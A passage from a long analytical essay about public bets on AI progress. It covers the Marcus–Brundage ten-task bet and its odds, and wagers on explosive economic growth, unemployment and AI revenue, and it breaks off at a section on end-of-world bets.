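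| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Experts |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient people |
| 8 | Write Oscar-level screenplays | The most proficient people |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries | The most proficient people |
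| 10 | Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people |

AI must do tasks seven to nine with "little or no human involvement". If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. It may consult anyone and take months to rule. It will judge whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it, for instance because writing obituaries isn't profitable. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, since people also need to see films before they can write good screenplays, but ten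 completely separate systems wouldn't count. The panel can also rule on how general the successful systems are.

Marcus and Brundage later made task ten easier. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who would soon make his own bet with Besiroglu, had raised concerns that under the original wording a system might have to formalise decades of earlier work before it could start on the proof itself, and he discussed the problem with Davis. The panel will now test the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it must succeed on all 20. The proofs may rely only on results that existing libraries of formal mathematics already contain, or that a system can connect to those libraries by reading a limited but unspecified number of extra pages.

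### Why three tasks decide the odds

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even. Marcus needs only about 9%. In an update to the terms, the two men said the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. The warning is sound, because accepting a bet implies only that the bettor thinks his chance of winning is at least the break-even probability. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

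However, both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner only chooses where the whole $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would do 80% as much good as his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning would gain him $400. He would still need a 91% chance of winning to break even. But the financial penalty for overconfidence is only a fifth of what it would be if the winner kept the money, so he mostly risks his reputation as a forecaster.

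Brundage loses the bet if AI fails any three of the ten tasks. The obvious candidates are the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. Suppose AI is certain to do the other seven, and that its chances on these three are equal and independent. Brundage then wins if AI does at least one of the three, and he has a 91% chance of winning if AI has a 55% chance on each. If AI's chance on each of the seven easier tasks is 95% instead of 100%, it needs about a 73% chance on each of the hard ones to give him the same 91%.

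The chances probably aren't independent, though, since a system that could write a great novel would have a good chance of writing a great screenplay. In the extreme case, where AI does either all three or none, Brundage needs a 91% chance of all three even if the other seven are certain.

Scott Alexander complained about this in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), agreeing with Besiroglu that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Marcus's public statements all sounded to Alexander as if modern AI was mostly hype, but the bet required Nobel-level science and Pulitzer-level books within three years. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-level discovery in 2026 but fall slightly short of a Pulitzer-level book, and Marcus would still claim victory over the optimists. Alexander thought progress this fast would be at about the 95th percentile of most people's expectations. A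 reader of the original announcement similarly said that any one of tasks seven, eight and nine would show more than AGI, and congratulated Marcus on a good deal.

Marcus has a fair defence. *2025 in AI predictions* records Brundage's 2025 forecast that there would "very roughly" be something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. Anyone who expects superhuman AI should expect it to write as well as the best people do. The tasks therefore suit Brundage's prediction, and he agreed to them at long odds. Alexander's complaint is better taken as a warning that Marcus could win even if AI progresses very fast.

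### The tasks in late 2026

A failure on any of the first five tasks would hurt Brundage's chances most. The films, novels and games must be new, which partly avoids the problem Marcus saw in Alexander's prompts. According to the review of predictions at the end of 2025, AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten. Models have become much better since then, and the panel may find that the task about novels mostly depends on what "reliably" means. The film task adds jokes and spoilers, which are matters of taste as well as understanding. For games, the panel can decide how many a system may fail to learn, because the requirement is "almost any".

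For the obituaries and legal briefs, the main risk is fabrication. A system that invents a case in one brief out of a hundred has a 61% chance of producing 50 clean briefs in a row and a 37% chance of producing 100. The terms don't specify how many briefs the panel should read. They do allow tailoring, which seems to let developers have the system look up every case before it finishes. People who use AI carelessly still get caught. Today in Tabs' *The kind of newsletter that made benches become men* mocked a new book about AI for being full of AI-invented quotes, but that is better evidence of how the book was written than of what a well-designed system could do for $1 million.

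Task six, the 10,000 lines of code, sets a very high standard. Working programmers rarely write that much without a bug, and nobody can easily prove that a large program has none. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model. The interface worked but had so many factual errors and missing parts that the researcher couldn't use it. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of getting it right on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. This was a single task, tried with little preparation before the models of autumn 2026 came out, so the result probably understates what those models could do with ten weeks of expert help.

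The evidence on books and screenplays is thin and indirect. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post that checks its writer's predictions for the year, asks whether AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired example of the form. The writer asked two AI models, and both answered that it clearly couldn't yet. Like a novel, a text adventure has to hold together over many hours, but it also has to work as a game. Today in Tabs called the Caribbean winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize AI-generated and bad. Even if the allegation is true, a regional prize for a short story falls far short of a Pulitzer for a book, though it would suggest that "Pulitzer-level" depends heavily on who is judging. The screenwriter Paul Schrader predicted in 2025 that the first AI feature film was two years away, but he didn't mention Oscars.

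The evidence on task nine, the Nobel-level discovery, has changed most since 2024, nearly all of it in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved, and that at least three of the results were of the highest theoretical interest, or "Fields Medal level". The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, at most a thousandth of the bet's limit. By the end of November, AI had also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

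Whether any of this counts depends on three phrases in the terms. The discovery must be "scientific", which may exclude mathematics, since it has no Nobel Prize. It must be "paradigm-shifting", and a proof of something most mathematicians already believed may not qualify. It must also need little or no human involvement, but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted in late November that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, but thought that anyone who harped on this misunderstood how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science.

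There is less evidence outside mathematics. On September 23 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that some people object to calling AI the discoverer, because scientific knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. The panel would have to address that objection. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that AI would help make a Nobel-winning discovery within a year, according to a *Guardian* report listed by PulseAugur. But he expected it to work with humans, so his prediction could come true and Brundage could still fail task nine.

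Task ten, translating proofs, is the expert-level task that AI looks most likely to pass. The Riemann proof was written in Lean, and 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean certificates. These were mostly new proofs by AI, whereas the bet requires translations of existing papers, but the skills overlap a great deal. The system must succeed on all 20 papers, so one that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need about 97% for an even chance. Lean helps because it rejects faulty proofs, so the system can keep trying until one works. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original theorem. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results. The panel will need mathematicians to read 20 statements, which is much less work than reading 20 proofs.

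If AI passes everything except the book and the screenplay, Brundage wins with exactly eight tasks. One more failure would lose him the bet, whether it came from a bug in the code, an invented legal case or a panel that doesn't count mathematics as science. His chances are much better than they looked when he made the bet, but it is hard to see how they could be as high as the 91% he needs to break even.

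### What the result could show about Marcus's views

Marcus's own assessment is harsher. He wrote on September 2, 2026 that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't go through them one by one, but complained that machines still make things up and can't write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. In 2025 he had predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of that year, and the review of predictions graded him correct. "Approximately zero" was easier to defend before October than it is now, and it would be hard to defend on task ten unless he insists on seeing the formal test of 20 papers.

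The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) acknowledged in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI". He wrote that it could also be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data, in a field where a computer can check the answers, and have no generality at all. He complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the system's design or its failure rate. Leech and colleagues soon reported that the model had been posed about 4,000 problems, which makes its success rate about 9%. The design matters more to Marcus's question about generality, and OpenAI didn't say in its report whether Lean only checked finished proofs or also guided the model as it worked.

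The ten tasks can't settle either of the questions Marcus and Alexander disagreed about in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus gave a 10% chance that AI could reach full AGI without a paradigm shift, and Alexander gave 40%. Marcus gave a 20% chance that it could do so without something that manipulates symbols, as a computer algebra program or a proof checker does, and Alexander gave 66%. If Brundage wins with the help of a system built around Lean, Marcus will have lost the bet, but he could argue that AI succeeded by adding the symbolic methods he had always said it needed. If AI fails because its novels aren't good enough, Alexander will have little reason to change his 40% estimate.

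A win for Marcus would be strong evidence against Brundage's view but weak evidence for Marcus's, because most people who thought AI was advancing quickly also expected Marcus to win. Someone who gave Brundage a 91% chance would have given Marcus 9%, while the Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus 83%. His win would therefore favour the forecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits. If Marcus privately put his chance at 99%, the win would favour him over the forecasters by only 99 to 83, or about a quarter of a bit.

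### Does silence mean anything?

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch. They said he could easily afford to lose half a million dollars, which was "chump change" to him. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) added that he could lose that much every day for the rest of his life and still be rich, and that he must have heard about the offer, given how much time he spent on Twitter. Marcus's later essay on superhuman AI drew the same conclusion, ending with "No wonder Elon hasn't taken the bet."

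But Musk could have ignored the offer whether or not he believed his forecast. If $500,000 is too little for him to mind losing, he would also have gained almost nothing by winning it. Accepting would have meant negotiating terms that his critics had drafted and giving those critics years of publicity, and a loss would have made headlines. A famous person who accepted one such challenge could also expect many more.

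How much Musk's silence reveals about his sincerity depends on how often he would accept such a bet if he believed his forecast. Suppose he would accept 2% of the time if he believed it and 1% of the time if he didn't. His silence would then be 98% likely if he were sincere and 99% likely if he weren't, a ratio of about 1.01, or roughly a seventieth of a bit of evidence. Silence would be more informative from someone who regularly bets on his opinions, such as Bryan Caplan. If such a person accepts 80% of offers when he believes what he has said and 20% when he doesn't, a refusal is four times as likely when he is insincere, which is two bits of evidence. These numbers are invented, but they show why a challenger needs to know the other person's betting habits before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

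Musk seems to have bet at least once. The writer Sam Harris says Musk lost a bet with him about whether the United States would have more than 35,000 COVID cases, refused to pay and attacked him personally when asked to. This is only Harris's side of the story, and Alexander repeated it in January 2025 without checking it. If the account is accurate, Musk has no principled objection to betting, which makes his silence slightly more telling. It also suggests that an acceptance would have been worth less than Marcus hoped, because Musk might not have paid if he lost.

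Marcus didn't need a bet to show that Musk's 2024 forecast was wrong, because Musk had given a date and it passed. Musk's 2022 forecast also has a date, and by January 2025 he was the favourite on Marcus's own five tasks. His silence in 2022 probably wasn't a sign that he would lose.

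## Can bets on the economy test claims about transformative AI?

Bets on the economy are a good test of predictions about growth and jobs, but a poor test of what AI can do. In August 2026 five people made the largest such bet, on whether American output per person will rise by 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. If it does, few people will deny that something transformative has happened. But AI could become extraordinarily capable without making the economy grow much faster.

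### Why bettors turned to the economy

By 2023 AI was passing tests faster than sceptics had expected, but the economy looked much the same. In July of that year Caplan, who already thought he would lose his exam bet with Matthew Barnett, made a second bet with him, this time on world output. Caplan had underestimated the software, but he still thought "hundreds of bottlenecks" would stop it from transforming the economy.

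The writer Freddie deBoer had another reason for using economic measures when he offered a bet in February 2026. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes him as saying that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas nobody has defined AGI scientifically, so people can keep changing what counts as AGI. Economic statistics also avoid Marcus's complaint about Alexander's image bet, since a company can't train a model on the national accounts in advance. The officials who compile the accounts have no stake in the result.

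The two sides also disagree widely about growth. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3% a year, while some people in the AI industry expect 30%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. After they read each other's arguments, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case, and their forecasts still didn't converge.

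### A 15% year

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of the August bet. William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000. The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 60/300, or 20%. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about a 3% chance each year.

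The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is 15% or more above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Most of the bet's clauses cover ways the official figure could pass or miss 15% for the wrong reason.

- **Recession rebounds.** Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6% in a year, but nobody is richer than before the slump. Measured from the previous peak, the growth is zero.
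- **AIs in the population.** If officials ever counted AI systems as part of the population, output per head could fall while total output soared. The bettors will therefore divide by the number of humans only.
- **Data revisions.** The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, publishes several estimates for each quarter. If one shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the third estimate. Otherwise the first qualifying figure settles the bet, and later revisions can't reopen it.
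- **Inflation.** Growth is adjusted for rising prices, and so are the payments. If consumer prices rise by 3% a year, Moll's $10,000 prize will be about $12,500 by early 2034.

Moll posted the clause about rebounds and MacAskill posted the one about humans, so each closed a loophole that could have made him lose the bet. The rule on revisions slightly favours MacAskill's side, which would win with a first estimate of 15.6% even if the bureau later cut it to 14%. If the bureau stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors haven't named one yet.

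The bet has no escrow, and the document calls it an "honor commitment backed by reputation". It consists of three separate bets between pairs of people, and Albanie and Cohen both depend on Ho, who would owe them $100,000 each if he lost. The bettors had a good reason to accept the risk that a loser won't pay. If Moll and Ho locked up $240,000 until early 2034 in an escrow account that paid no interest, they would give up about $80,000 in interest at 4% a year, more than the $60,000 they could win.

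By November more people seem to have joined the bet. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on a summary by Kling, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson, who proposed such bets in 1990, on Moll's. It gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, double the August amounts.

The 15% threshold is far above the current growth in American output per person, which is about 2% a year. Total output rose by nearly 19% in 1942 because the country was mobilising for war. Another such mobilisation could win MacAskill the bet, since the terms don't require AI to be the cause. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, has growth reaching 15% by 2030 only in its "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half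 of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That figure is for total output. If the population grew by 0.5% that year, output per person would grow by 14.4%, just short of what MacAskill needs, though he would have three more years.

Moll would also win if output per person grew by a steady 14% a year for six years, even though it would more than double. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Most of that range is below the bet's threshold, so MacAskill could lose even if Amodei is right. The bet is a better test of the other forecasts they cite, such as growth of 30% a year or an economy that doubles annually in the 2030s.

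In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Alex Tabarrok, who called a bet a tax on bullshit, describes the disagreement as genuine and important and says he would side with Moll.

### Longer bets on world output

Barnett had already made two bets on faster growth over a longer period. In the first, against Ted Sanders, he wins if either inflation-adjusted world output or world energy consumption in any year before 2043 is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. In the second, against Caplan, only output counts. The 30% threshold matches the definition of explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). Barnett risks $1,000 to win $4,000 from Sanders, and $500 to win $2,000 from Caplan, so he breaks even on each bet if his chance of winning it is 20%. The Sanders bet is better for him because it gives him a second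 way to win at the same odds. Energy consumption might also show a boom that official output figures had missed.

Barnett argues that factories can make computing hardware much faster than people can raise children, and that software is easy to copy. A growing number of AI workers could also make discoveries that improve the AIs. Caplan replies that political bottlenecks are the hardest to remove, and asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. But the bet's terms require only 30% growth, and at that rate output would take more than two and a half years to double. His point about permits still applies, but it is weaker against 30% growth than against 100%. Caplan also considers an AI that could persuade regulators to approve anything by tomorrow, and dismisses it as fantasy because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be.

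The loser of each of Barnett's bets will owe an amount tied to a stock index. If Sanders loses, he will owe whatever $4,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund in July 2023 is worth when the bet is settled. Barnett's stake is $1,000 on the same terms. If the fund has tripled, a loss would cost Sanders $12,000 or Barnett $3,000. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and either man can cover his stake by buying the shares at the start and keeping them. Caplan accepted the same arrangement because, if Barnett is right, a fixed $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043.

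Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a bet that would also cover disaster. Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. He breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%.

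Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of 7.2% a year. Steady growth at that rate would win Karnofsky his bet but lose Barnett both of his. A single year of 30% growth followed by a return to 3% would do the opposite. Halving would win for Karnofsky whether AI or something else, such as a nuclear war, was the cause. (Bets on human extinction need a different design, because nobody would be left to collect.)

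| Side expecting upheaval | Opponent | Event | Stakes | Break-even probability | Payment tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen | Moll, Ho | US output per person 15% above its earlier peak by end of 2033 | $60,000 v $240,000 | 20% | Consumer prices |
| Barnett | Sanders | World output or energy use 30% above its earlier peak by 2043 | $1,000 v $4,000 | 20% | S&P 500 |
| Barnett | Caplan | World output 30% above its earlier peak by 2043 | $500 v $2,000 | 20% | S&P 500 |
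| Karnofsky | Caplan | World output four times or half its 2024 level by end of 2044 | $1,000 v $5,000 | 16.7% | Consumer prices |

The bet with Karnofsky also differs in what counts as output. Moll and MacAskill use an official series, which anyone can look up. Caplan and Karnofsky mean output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that build huge amounts of stuff in outer space for their own purposes. National statisticians might not count this, but Caplan would. The wording protects Karnofsky from losing because a boom doesn't appear in the official statistics, but it requires someone to estimate output that hasn't been measured.

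Caplan, who has $5,000 at stake, judges whether output has passed one of the thresholds. Karnofsky is protected because Caplan need only find it "plausible" that it has. If either man dies, no money will change hands, but a backup judge from Caplan's list, starting with Tabarrok, will still declare a winner. A reader joked about output reaching only 3.99 times its 2024 level, which would repeat Caplan's narrow win on the European Union. Because no official figure would settle the matter, Caplan would have to decide whether output had plausibly reached four times its 2024 level.

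### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

DeBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically normal on February 14, 2029. He set 17 conditions and would lose if any of them failed. Traders in the Manifold market *Will the US economy still be "normal"* have put a probability on each condition.

| Condition for deBoer to win | Traders' probability |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, below 0.60 | 92% |
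| Median computing wage no more than 60% lower in real terms | 92% |
| Five largest companies no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Inflation averaging between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Unemployment no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Median household income down no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | 87% |
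| S&P 500 between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
| Professional and business employment down no more than 35% | 87% |
| Top 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| Real GDP between 30% lower and 35% higher | 86% |
| Combined jobs in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing down no more than 45% | 85% |
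| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| No official occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

If the 17 conditions were independent, the traders' probabilities for each would imply an 8% chance that all of them hold. Yet traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put that chance at 61%. They must think the conditions are closely linked, so that an upheaval would break many at once, and without an upheaval nearly all would hold. Their 61% is not far below the highest possible figure, 71%, which is the probability of the least likely condition.

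The individual figures are probably too low, which makes the link look stronger than it is. A price of 89% implies an 11% chance that unemployment will exceed 18% within three years, which is hard to believe, and one trader gave most of the conditions less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But Manifold uses play money, and few traders will tie theirs up until 2029 to push a price from 89% to 99%.

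Many readers thought the limits absurdly wide. In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer replied that unemployment had reached 15% during the pandemic, and that he had found it hard to choose limits that wouldn't make him lose because of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. The GDP limit allows growth of 10% a year for three years. The productivity limit is much tighter, at 20% over three years, or 6.3% a year, so an AI boom would probably break it first. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade.

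Of deBoer's conditions, the one on occupations needed the clearest definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has 23 major groups of occupations but more than 800 detailed ones, and he didn't say which he meant. If each of 800 occupations had an independent 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. A Manifold trader suggested interpreters and translators as a likely case. The forum writer zeshen backed deBoer on every condition except this one, which Kling thought rash. Without it, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he expected many or all of the limits to be exceeded within six to eight years. He therefore thought deBoer could win and still be wrong about AI.

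Alexander turned down the three-year version. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that he expected AGI around the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, and the bet was still unsettled on February 18. They don't appear to have agreed on terms since.

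DeBoer's complaint fits Alexander less well than it fits people like Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had said that month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Alexander's refusal was consistent with his forecasts. In June 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. If that happened, he gave a 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years later. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by 2030 on this path.

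But "the same bet for 2036" would have needed new limits to test the same claim. Over ten years, the 35% limit on GDP growth allows only 3% a year, and a 20% limit on productivity growth allows only 1.8%. With those limits, Alexander could have won because of an ordinary good decade for the economy.

### Unemployment and AI revenue

Vasco Grilo (2025) describes a simpler bet on jobs in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*. If American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one Grilo chooses. Manheim breaks even on average if the chance of unemployment exceeding that threshold is one in three. Unemployment was about 4% in the autumn of 2026. If it starts 2027 at that level and rises steadily, it will have to reach 12% by December to average 8%.

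Manheim expected AI to take jobs, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. He argued that if AI companies did well, workers would lose jobs to AI, and if the companies did badly, the stock market would crash. He could therefore win the bet whether AI succeeded or failed. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that unemployment and productivity rising together would be a better sign of automation. In a typical recession, output falls along with employment, but if machines are replacing workers, output can keep growing even as employment falls.

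Manheim also said he thought the odds were close to fair and he was betting mostly to put his views on record. Another forum user, Dan Keys, objected that people should make bets they expect to be very profitable. A bet at roughly fair odds gives outsiders a reasonably good idea of what one bettor believes, but it gives neither side much reason to look for better information. Grilo and Manheim hadn't planned what to do if the statistics stopped or became unreliable. When a reader raised this, they discussed using another source, appointing an arbiter or calling the bet off.

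A bet on AI companies' revenue is nearly over. Remmelt and Marcus (an experienced trader, not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus) bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt risks $5,000 to win $25,000, so he breaks even at 16.7%. He put his chance at about 25% and Marcus put it at 4%, which gave them expected profits of $2,500 and $3,800. They defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

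- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the end of 2026.

All three companies are earning far more than this, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost. But he had expected a crash by 2029, not necessarily by 2026, and the bet measured sales, while he thought a crash would most likely hit investment and leave subscription revenue mostly intact. His loss is evidence against an early collapse in sales, but it is very weak evidence about whether investors have overpaid for data centres.

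### Capable AI without fast growth

The growth bets have a similar weakness. Moll is betting against fast growth, but he isn't sceptical about AI. Moll and Imas write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. They already regard a doubling of the economy in 15 years, which requires growth of 4.7% a year, as massive. Growing tenfold over the same period would require 16.6% a year.

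They accept that explosive growth is possible in standard economic theory. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer limits growth, because businesses can keep building machines. But in practice this depends on five assumptions: automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what it produces, firms must invest and find buyers, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much, and AI must speed up research itself.

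The second assumption matters because growth statistics weight each industry by its share of spending, so an industry may contribute less to measured growth as AI lowers its prices. For example, if an automated industry accounts for 20% of spending and raises its output by 50% in a year, it adds 10 percentage points to growth. If its prices then fall so far that it accounts for only 5% of spending, another 50% increase adds just 2.5 points.

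"Weak links" are what economists call the parts of production that AI can't speed up. If a building takes ten months, six for design and paperwork and four for construction, an AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would make the whole process only two and a half times as fast. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites work by two leading growth economists in which weak links leave output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey thinks differing views of these bottlenecks explain much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists.

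Businesses also need time to adapt. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, discussed why productivity hadn't surged and unemployment was still 4.1%, although the range of tasks AI could do alone was doubling every four to seven months. He said companies first have to reorganise their data and pay for expensive experiments, so the benefits come later (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). He estimated that existing models, as people already used them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would be a big change for the American economy, but far too small for MacAskill to win his bet.

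A win for Moll would therefore be much weaker evidence about AI's abilities than a win for MacAskill. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2033, and a 25% chance of a year of 15% growth if it can, but thinks such growth is impossible without such AI. That person's 70% should fall only to about 64% if Moll wins, but rise to 100% if MacAskill wins. These figures are invented, but anyone who expects long delays between capability and growth will get a similar result. A win for Moll would give almost no reassurance to someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that growth may stay ordinary until AI kills everyone.

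The bet still directly tests Moll and MacAskill's disagreement about growth, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a bet on capability. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar mistake when he cited Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and challenged him to bet at 3-to-1 odds that knowledge-work employment would be collapsing by the end of that year. Other readers pointed out that AI might be capable of doing a job without actually doing it. One added that if output grew tenfold, the 10% of work left for humans could be as large as all work had been before.

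### Winning when everybody is rich

The other objection is that MacAskill, Barnett and Karnofsky may win money just when they need it least. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Suppose fast growth would make a bettor *k* times as rich as he would otherwise be. At 4-to-1 odds, betting on fast growth is worth it to him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above *k*/(*k* + 4). That threshold is the usual 20% if fast growth would make him no richer, 33% if it would make him twice as rich and 56% if it would make him five times as rich. He may therefore refuse the bet even though he thinks fast growth is more likely than the odds imply.

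This matters little for the August bet. A single year of 15% growth instead of 2% would make the average person only about 13% richer, which raises the break-even probability to 22%. It matters more for Karnofsky, who gets 5-to-1 odds. If quadrupled output made him four times as rich as he would otherwise be, he would need a 44% chance of winning to break even. If output halved and his income halved with it, he would need only a 9% chance, because the money would be worth more to him.

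Paying in stock-index value largely solves the problem if share prices rise as fast as incomes. A bettor who is five times as rich receives five times as much, and his break-even probability returns to 20%. Adjusting for consumer prices doesn't solve it, because the payment would only buy the same amount of goods as before. The index could lag behind incomes if most of the gains went to companies outside it or to governments through taxes.

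If MacAskill won, Moll would give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or reducing existential risks. But the charity would receive the money only after explosive growth had appeared in the official figures, when it might be too late for much of the work.

For other bettors, the objection works the other way. Manheim said that money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right about unemployment. Remmelt planned to spend his winnings on organising communities to resist AI companies weakened by a crash. Moll and Ho also benefit from this effect, since they would pay only in a boom.

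People who expect fast growth can also buy shares. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice. They have told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay off if the whole stock market rises sharply. These investments can offer larger stakes and better odds than a personal bet, though they depend on company profits as well as output. Thomas Kwa had suggested a more than 25% chance that world energy use would jump by a quarter in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000 on it, but Kwa declined. He thought financial markets would probably give him better odds, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

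## Can anyone bet on the end of the world?

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. MacAskill will be alive to collect if he is right about growth, but someone who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction can only lose, because if he is right, he and his opponent are both dead. In an end-of-world bet, the optimist therefore hands over money at the start, and the pessimist repays it with a premium if humanity survives. Caplan has made two such bets about AI, and Vasco Grilo, who bet on unemployment with David Manheim, has made another. Whether these bets are good deals depends at least as much on interest rates and trust as on the chance of extinction, so they are weaker evidence of what either side believes than they seem.

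### Three bets

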